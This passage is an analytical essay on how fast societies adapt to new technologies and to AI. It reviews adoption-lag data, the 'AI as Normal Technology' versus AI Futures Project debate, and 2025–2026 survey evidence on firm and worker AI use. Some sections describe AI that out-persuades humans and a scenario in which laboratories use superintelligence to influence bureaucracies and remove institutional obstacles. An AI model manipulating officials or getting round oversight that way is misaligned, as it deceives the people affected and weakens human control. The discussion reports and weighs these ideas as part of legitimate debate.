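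Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Their 2008 draft had put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any particular technology or country. In that draft, they attributed 54% of the variation to differences between technologies and only 18% to differences between countries. They also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster throughout the two centuries studied, a trend that began long before computers.

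Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
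| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The downward trend is real but probably less steep than it appears in the table. The sample includes only technologies that many countries have adopted, so it leaves out recent ones that are spreading slowly. No invention of the 1990s, for example, can yet have a fifty-year lag. Among inventions from before 1990, which this omission affects less, the lag shortened by about 0.9% for each later year of invention, or about 60% over a century. For the mobile networks, Fink and colleagues also counted people within range of a signal, even if they didn't own a phone.

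The starting dates are debatable too. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars before 1900. Their summary gives average lags of 50 years for technologies that appeared before 1950 and 15 years for those that appeared after 2000. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their estimates for the two post-2000 technologies in the sample, seven years for 3G and two for 4G.

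A bigger limitation for the timeline argument is that these lags cover only the time until a technology arrives. The estimated lag for electricity is close to zero in the countries it reached first, yet American factories took forty years to reorganise around it. Countries that get a technology late may also use it less. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the average technology about half as intensively as rich ones, even after it arrives. Mobile networks are an exception. On the same measure, their coverage in developing countries is about equal to that in rich ones or higher.

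If anything, a shorter adoption lag therefore supports premise 2. It means that new technologies reach people sooner, but it is not evidence that laws, skills and institutions also adjust sooner.

### Economic use and social protection

A factory owner who reorganised production paid for the change and kept the profit. In such cases economic use and adaptation happen together, because the technology is worth little until its owner has adapted to it. But many technologies profit their users while harming other people, so the users have little reason to wait for society to adjust.

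Early industrial Britain is the best-known example. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46% but real wages rose by only about 12%. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30% higher by 1840. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by about 123% compared with about 90%, but two generations had already spent their working lives in the pause.

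Allen's explanation is mainly economic. New machines increased the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits took a growing share of income until investment caught up. On this account, investment rather than better laws ended the pause, and faster lawmaking might have shortened it only a little. Historians also dispute the size of the pause, and workers do better in Gregory Clark's wage series than in the one Allen used. The laws were slow in any case. Cotton mills had used water-powered machinery since the 1770s, but Parliament did not appoint the first factory inspectors until 1833.

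Cars spread much faster than the rules that made them safer. By 1929 Americans owned about 23 million, roughly one for every five people. Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars in 1966, nearly forty years later. About 49,000 people had died on the roads the year before. In 1984, more than fifty years after 1929, New York became the first state to require adults to wear seat belts.

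However, Americans had begun adapting to cars well before the federal law. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell by more than three-quarters, from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, as states licensed drivers, engineers built better roads, and people became used to traffic. Total deaths still rose over that period because people drove so much more. The rate per mile then fell to 1.1 by 2019.

The history of road safety therefore supports premise 2 but weakens the conclusion people draw from it. The full adjustment took most of a century, but safety measures saved lives throughout that period. Even someone in 1925 who expected a new form of transport to replace the car by 1970 would have had good reason to install traffic lights.

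### Are societies getting faster at adapting?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, thinks societies have become better at adapting, even relative to how fast things now change. He says people who worry about the pace of change wrongly assume that societies adapt at a fixed speed. He argues that scientists detect problems sooner because they monitor far more than they used to, and that modern communications, transport and manufacturing then allow a faster response.

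He compares two substances that destroyed factory workers' jaws. Manufacturers used white phosphorus in matches from 1830, and most countries did not ban it until around 1912, more than 80 years later. Radium paint for glowing watch dials came into use in about 1914 and was gone by 1970 at the latest, at most 56 years later. He also points to the ozone layer, where scientists discovered the damage early enough to prevent widespread harm.

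The radium example is weak support for a claim about speed, since 56 years is most of a lifetime. The ozone example is better. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants could destroy ozone, and governments signed a treaty to limit them in 1987, 13 years after the warning but more than half a century after the chemicals were invented. Leaded petrol is a counterexample. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public health scientists were warning about it by 1925, but the United States did not ban it completely from ordinary road vehicles until 1996. Early detection achieved little for decades because the people who profited from lead could resist restrictions on it.

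Crawford says that he chose his examples from memory, without a systematic survey, and that confirmation bias may have affected them. He also allows that change could outpace adaptation in the future, which he would see as a reversal of the historical trend. His argument gives reason to doubt any fixed figure for how long adaptation takes, but it doesn't establish how much faster societies have become at adapting.

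### The pandemic

Societies can make some adjustments quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, managers who had resisted remote work for years accepted it within weeks. Americans did about 7% of their paid workdays at home in 2019 and about 60% in May 2020, according to surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis.

COVID-19 vaccine development was surprisingly fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Researchers at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

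Both successes relied on slow earlier work. Researchers had been developing mRNA, the molecule the vaccine is based on, for decades, and had learned from two earlier coronaviruses which part of the virus to target. Office workers already had laptops, broadband and video-call software. The pandemic therefore showed how fast societies could put existing tools to use once nearly everyone agreed it was urgent, but it is weaker evidence of how long they would have needed without those tools.

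Speed also varied widely between countries. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Some of the changes did not last. The US Congress expanded payments to parents in 2021, and child poverty fell to 5.2% on the government's broader measure, but the payments lapsed and the rate rose to 12.4% the next year. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. Remote work declined but survived. By 2023 the share of American workdays at home had fallen below 30%, still about four times the level before the pandemic. It survived in part because many workers and firms wanted it, while the payments depended on political support that they lost.

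These cases count against premise 2 where the tools exist and a government can act by decree. They are poor evidence about pension reform or workforce retraining, which need agreement that lasts for decades.

### A technology that could help with its own adoption

These inventions could do little to organise their own use. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, train the workers or explain to the owner why the change would be profitable. More capable AI might do all three, so it could remove some of the delays that slowed earlier technologies. Electrification may not be a good analogy for AI, but its history shows which delays better advice could have shortened.

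If an adviser had given factory owners the best possible layout in 1883, they would have saved much of the 18 years that passed before Crocker could report gains of 20–30%. But reliable motors of more than one horsepower did not exist until 1885, cheap power came only after 1914, and many owners had steam-powered plants that were still worth running. Even if perfect advice had saved all 18 years, about two decades of the delay would have remained. To shorten those, the adviser would also have had to make power and buildings cheaper. Very capable AI might do this, but it would have to build things as well as plan them.

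Some technologies have helped spread themselves in more limited ways. People can use the internet to learn how to use the internet, and companies can deliver new software over it almost for free. The internet has one of the shortest lags in Fink and colleagues' data, which is consistent with this effect. But it also reached most people through existing telephone lines, and the data can't separate the two causes.

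The historical record cannot set a minimum time for adapting to AI, because people had to do all the planning for earlier technologies. A technology that could take over some of that planning might spread faster than any of them. The record can still show which delays had little to do with a lack of knowledge. For example, leaded petrol stayed on sale for seventy years after the first warnings, and American states took decades to copy Germany's scheme for injured workers.

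If AI shortens only the delays that come from ignorance, firms will start using it sooner while legislatures move at about their old pace. The period when people use a technology without adequate protection would begin earlier and could last just as long. Premise 2 would still be true of the slowest protections, and partial measures would have more harm to prevent in the meantime.

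## Will AI spread as slowly as earlier technologies?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow roughly the course that electricity and the internet took, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI, as they have of other tools, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity as a normal technology. They call their forecast the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

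If they are right, premise 1 of the timeline argument fails for any early date. The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander helped write. Narayanan and Kapoor answered parts of it in September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They chose not to respond point by point because they thought the two sides understood the disagreement differently.

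### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often confuse. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the spread of that use across society.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from software, using slightly different names for the later stages. Language models are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The last stage, adaptation, is "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made to fit each user.

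Rapid progress in methods may do little to speed up the whole process, because each stage has its own limits. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, products based on it take three, people need five to learn to use them well, and organisations need another fifteen to adapt to them. If AI made the first stage instantaneous, the total would fall from 25 years to 23. The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones, since companies learn what to build by watching people use their existing products. This feedback continued for decades with electricity, computers and the internet.

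Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could automate most of the economy all at once. Once machines do a task, its cost and value tend to fall, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. They therefore expect the effects to reach different industries at different times.

The September guide adds that the last stage is the least predictable. People's habits change slowly but fairly steadily, while reforms that need many parties to agree may not happen at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone.

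*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this doesn't mean AI will continue to resemble earlier inventions. The post is right about the logic, because a technology that starts gradually can still accelerate later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need reasons to think that the limits will hold for much more capable systems. They offer two, one about safety and the other about how AI learns.

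### Caution in high-stakes uses

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. The list includes systems that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables. Few use more complex machine learning, and none uses transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI use in these areas lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason.

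Their example of the danger is a tool that Epic, a medical software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the variables used to train it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool could therefore score well on the test data by detecting that a doctor had already made the diagnosis, which didn't help patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed.

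Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they first look. The list of 50 systems cannot show how much of the delay is due to caution. If a complex model predicts reoffending hardly better than a simple one, a court has no reason to switch, however safe the complex model is. The sepsis case shows that errors in complex models are hard to catch, but also that hospitals used a faulty tool on patients before anyone caught its errors.

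The AI Futures Project argues that the list covers only the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group says nobody had tested. Grok's developer withdrew it briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

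The group also argues that individuals can bypass institutions. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander, a doctor, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI to check it for problems.

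Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures don't show what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think this use is sensible, because even an unreliable system can help people find mistakes. But they expect malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing the decision itself to AI.

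A year or so of growth can't explain the gap between 76% and 12%, so the surveys probably asked different doctors about different things. But both sides accept that some doctors consult AI about diagnosis and treatment, and neither claims that hospitals have given it the final say. The AI Futures Project is right that AI can enter a high-stakes decision without any institution approving it, though Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that this falls well short of reorganising medicine around AI. When doctors use AI without their hospital's approval, social adaptation becomes harder, because the hospital can't easily supervise a use it doesn't know about.

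The two sides also disagree about how to measure diffusion. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of a technology's importance. It notes that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. This is a fair objection to counting hours, though a single consultation changes little about how an office works.

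Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving millions of people access to a product is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Yet they concede that instant access has removed a useful delay. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s often tried it at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall, and they learned its risks gradually. With AI, people have to decide about each new ability as soon as it appears.

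### Learning from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main reason for expecting slow progress is that AI must learn many valuable skills through practice in the world. DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars also improved with practice, as better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and companies could expand their tests only gradually.

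Less dangerous work has a milder version of the same problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the *capability-reliability gap*. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 99%, it could make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps. Finding and fixing such rare errors takes a lot of practice.

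Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and privacy rules can stop them from sharing data. The learning may therefore have to happen separately in each industry, or even in each organisation. New knowledge about people takes even longer to acquire, because testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on those it affects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let such experiments expand quickly, and think societies should not.

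The AI Futures Project replies that these delays depend on how much data AI needs. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some manage passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If AI could learn as much from each example as a teenager does, it would not need twenty years. The group sees no reason why AI's data efficiency should stay at or below the human level.

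Narayanan and Kapoor don't address this directly in the September guide. They come closest in their original essay, where they note that language models can already learn some tasks, but only a limited set, from a few examples in a prompt. There may be no single breakthrough that makes learning efficient for every task. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post who had taught people to ride motorcycles gave a different answer. He observed that beginners steer correctly without being told how, so they may be applying skills they already have to new controls. If so, the figure of twenty hours of practice greatly understates the experience they rely on.

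Better data efficiency would still weaken the argument from self-driving cars considerably, but developers would still need to show that a system is safe. To be 95% confident that a driverless car does no worse than the 2019 American rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, a regulator who looked only at deaths would need about 270 million miles of driving without a death, however quickly the car had learned. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need more than five years. Ten thousand cars would need about six months, but a cautious regulator might not allow so many on the road before seeing the evidence. Regulators can shorten the wait by counting minor crashes, accepting simulations, or trusting the system after a short test, as they do when they license teenage drivers.

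### Whether a few adopters are enough

The strongest support for the timeline argument is the claim that wide adoption may not matter. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their newest models. They could automate their own research and set off an intelligence explosion while hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt AI. The group expects the laboratories to use the resulting superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

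Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems improving their own design would not produce superintelligence in this sense. Many of the limits on what AI can do, such as missing data, laws and other people's decisions, lie outside the system, and a better design does not remove them. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also leave out military AI because, they say, it is partly secret and works differently. The AI Futures Project objects that armies depend on civilian AI companies and are central to any arms race. This omission is a gap in the case for slow diffusion, because a military that fears a rival may accept risks that a hospital would refuse.

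Slow diffusion also offers less protection against deliberate harm. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. They said the two views rest on separate arguments. Effects on jobs have to wait for products, new ways of working and regulation, while an attacker does not need an organisation to adopt anything. The damage attackers do depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

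This distinction limits how far the normal-technology thesis bears on premise 2. A pension office may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, while its computer security team may have only months to respond to a new method of attack. The thesis therefore gives people who fear harm no reason to expect plenty of time to adapt.

### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 members of both teams attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Five of the authors, including Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Lifland, then described what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025).

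Their agreement depends on a demanding threshold, *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on its own and coordinate with other systems at least as well as top humans. Both teams broadly expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI takes over one part of the research process, another part will hold up the rest, and that industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI may stop behaving this way somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

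In return, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal, and their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can come only from long experience in the world. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts for a related milestone, the Automated Coder, to earlier dates.

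People who cite *AI 2027* as a reason to ignore slow adjustment may not realize that its authors expect AI to spread gradually through the economy until close to the arrival of strong AGI. For the timeline argument, this matters more than the dates. Even on the authors' view, firms and governments will have to do the ordinary work of adaptation for some years, and the question is how many.

### Two predictions about human limits

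Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to greatly surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, because people already perform close to the best possible level at many others. Their essay includes two predictions that recent results can at least partly test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

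Both predictions matter for how fast AI is adopted. An AI that could persuade officials far better than any lobbyist might get them to remove the institutional obstacles that the case for slow diffusion depends on.

The argument about forecasting rests on *irreducible error*, the error that remains however good the forecaster is. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If an event has probability *p* on the available evidence and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

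*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Some forecasting error is unavoidable. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an average of 0.22. Even a perfect AI would therefore score only slightly better than a competent person.

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think people have reached the minimum. Researchers identified superforecasters who did better than the professional pundits an observer in 1980 might have thought were the best possible, and then found ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the minimum error was never fixed. Better polls, for example, lower it, and better tools, including AI, improve human forecasters too. They claim only that forecasting is unlike chess, where huge amounts of fast calculation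 give computers a decisive advantage.

An AI system has since won one of the seasonal cups held by Metaculus, a forecasting website. This counts against the spirit of the prediction but does not settle whether it is right, because beating the other entrants in a tournament is different from beating a trained team with tools, and luck plays a large part. In the example above, the perfect forecaster would need roughly 340 independent questions to show a lead clearly larger than chance would produce, and one season probably has fewer.

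A better test would compare AI alone, a trained team with simple tools, and the same team with AI. The prediction fails if AI alone clearly beats the team with simple tools. If Narayanan and Kapoor also allow the team to use the best AI, the prediction becomes much weaker, because the team could match the AI just by copying its answers.

The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are trained, and the difference is large.

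Strictly speaking, this result does not contradict the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By the same standard, raising donations does not show that AI can persuade people to do something dangerous or ruinous. They also left open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. But they claimed, more broadly, that human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible, and AI's threefold advantage makes that hard to believe for fundraising. If the claim fails there, we can less safely assume it holds for more dangerous kinds of persuasion, which researchers cannot ethically test in full.

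### AI as a social technology

Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the terms of this debate. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell describes it as an argument about "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths, monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, here stand for superintelligent AI with its own agenda. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) proposed seeing these models mainly as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated. Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026).

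They define a *social technology* as a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Their main examples are markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each works by reducing a complicated reality to a summary, which they call a *coarse-graining*. A price summarises much of what a buyer would otherwise need to know about how a product was made. A census summarises a population so that officials can govern it. On this account, a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and its users deal indirectly with the people who wrote that text.

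Every summary leaves something out, and what it omits affects who has power over whom. Statistical models perform well on average by doing worse on rare cases, and they may give no sign that a case is rare. Suppose a welfare office replaces its application form with a model trained on past decisions. The form may have had no box for an unusual family, but a clerk could see that it was missing. The model will produce a recommendation anyway, and the family may find it harder to show what went wrong.

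Farrell and Shalizi place AI in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution, saying half in jest that the Singularity began two centuries ago and proved messier than anyone could have known. They argue that bureaucracies and large markets were themselves inventions that made large-scale industrial production possible, not just adjustments to new machines. This complicates the assumption behind premise 2 that technology advances first and society then tries to catch up. If AI changes how a welfare office or a market processes information, the institution itself is changing while it is supposed to be adapting.

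They also reject part of premise 3. They expect AI, like earlier social technologies, to ease some old problems of social organisation, worsen others and create new ones, and they do not expect AGI to solve these problems. But they give no rates or dates and say that the consequences are impossible to predict, so we cannot tell from their account whether AI will spread quickly. Their view that models are not agents in the making also supports their position less than it may seem to. A system built from summaries of human text could still carry out long projects with little supervision, and what it did would matter more than whether scholars called it an agent.

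### What would favour each view

Much of the news about AI does not help decide between the normal-technology thesis and the AI Futures Project's view. Interest in the thesis rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly. They say a breakthrough should not count against them for the same reason. High benchmark scores would not help either, because in the Asterisk statement both teams thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They disagree about how much one can infer about real work from such scores.

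Evidence of how AI performs and spreads outside tests would be more useful. The table draws on the two teams' arguments and their joint statement.

| Where to look | Favours normal technology | Favours the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Automating some tasks leaves progress waiting on others | Progress accelerates sharply once AI does all the research |
| Learning new work | Each industry needs its own products and years of trials | One system learns unfamiliar jobs from a few examples |
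| High-stakes decisions | Institutions keep control and approve new uses slowly | Institutions hand over decisions soon after AI can make them |
| Strong AGI | Nobody has deployed it by late 2035 | Companies deploy it before then |

Some of these tests are more decisive than others. If strong AGI arrived by 2035, it would refute the normal-technology thesis by its authors' own account. If it didn't, the rival view would only become less likely, since some of that view's supporters allow for later dates. The tests in the first two rows could provide evidence sooner. If laboratories automated nearly all their research and progress hardly accelerated, the AI Futures Project would lose the main reason for its short timelines, even if AI use was growing quickly elsewhere.

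Farrell and Shalizi's account would gain support if AI's main effects came from changing how offices, markets and governments classify people, and if those effects varied widely between institutions that used the same model. It would lose support if AI systems began to pursue their own aims across many settings, in ways that depended little on the institutions around them.

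## How fast have firms, workers and governments adapted to AI so far?

By late 2026 most working-age Americans had tried generative AI, and about a quarter of American firms were using AI of some kind. How firms organise work, what they earn and what the law requires of them have changed more slowly. Many arguments about the speed of adaptation go wrong by treating figures for access to AI as measures of use, or figures for use as measures of results.

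### Access

OpenAI counted 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up ten percentage points from a year earlier.

The best record for firms is a survey that the US Census Bureau repeats every two weeks. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the Bureau sends each round to 200,000 businesses out of 1.2 million and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable.

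Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that, on the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) put the share at 22% in July. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used data from the old wording to argue that business adoption had stalled, just before the share on the new wording began to climb.

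Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison's averages of the latest six survey rounds are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, use did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) reports that most firms that don't use AI think it doesn't apply to their operations. AI use in health care and social assistance rose faster than the average, from 18.1% to 27.6%, but a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts as an adopter, so the sector may still be cautious about other uses.

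Other surveys give very different levels of adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three from late 2025. In one, about 18% of firms had adopted AI, and in another, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the third, a survey of senior executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force, according to TechInformed's account of the comparison.

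Firm size explains part of the gap. If nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 110 employees does, only 10% of the firms are adopters, but they employ 55% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Census data by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%. That still leaves a gap of 46 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. TechInformed lists other likely causes, including the wording of the questions, how much use counts as adoption, what each respondent knows about the firm, and a wish to look up to date.

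Estimates of AI adoption also depend on which businesses are sampled. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but the data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Trends within one survey are therefore safer evidence than comparisons between surveys.

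Firms have predicted their own adoption well. Early in 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The following winter, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and Tran reports that it was 22% in July. National surveys suggest that generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s (St. Louis Fed, *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*). Access is spreading quickly, but computers took decades to produce their full benefits.

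### Hours of use

Bick, Blandin and Deming also survey workers every quarter. Their latest results, in the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, are for the second quarter of 2026. In that survey, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Workers used it in 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1%.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The economists ask users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, in brackets from less than one hour to more than four, and count non-users as saving nothing. Averaged over all workers, the 2026 figure is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. If users work about as many hours as everyone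 else, they save a little over two hours on average. A Census Bureau survey gives a similar impression, with about a third of recent users saying they had finished tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*).

If the share of work hours saved by AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, it will reach 10% in about 2041, but if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in 2031. Seven quarterly readings are too few to show which path it is following, and the latest was barely higher than the one before.

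Workers may also misjudge the time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The number of users is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026), well below the 41% in Allen's comparison. That difference is larger than the total growth in weekly use that Bick and his colleagues recorded between 2024 and 2026.

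AI use has spread to most occupations, but for most job tasks, only a minority of workers use it. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). At least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations, and for less than 3% of job tasks.

### Reorganisation and profit

Electric motors brought the largest gains after factory owners rearranged their factories, so the number of firms that have changed how they work may be a better measure of adaptation to AI than the number that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

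The consulting firm McKinsey asks directly about reorganisation in its latest survey, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own. That share was up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

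Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Just 6% both attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant, a share that was also flat. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents, which implies about 28% of all respondents.

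This difference is weak evidence that redesign causes profit. The successful group contains only 92 respondents, and successful organisations may have more money and attention to devote to redesign. Most respondents are executives or senior managers, nobody checked their claims against accounts, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change. The 37% figure would also stay the same if AI's contribution to profit doubled at every firm that already had one.

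@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports similar results from a larger survey, in which economists asked executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the years 2023 to 2025. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% saw no effect on productivity. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

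### From more code to more software

AI has spread further in software development than in most other work, and programmers leave detailed records of what they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users use AI privately.

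Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and issued only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that other people can use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by *weak links*. People still have to review code and prepare releases, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. In a simplified, one-stage version of their model, output is

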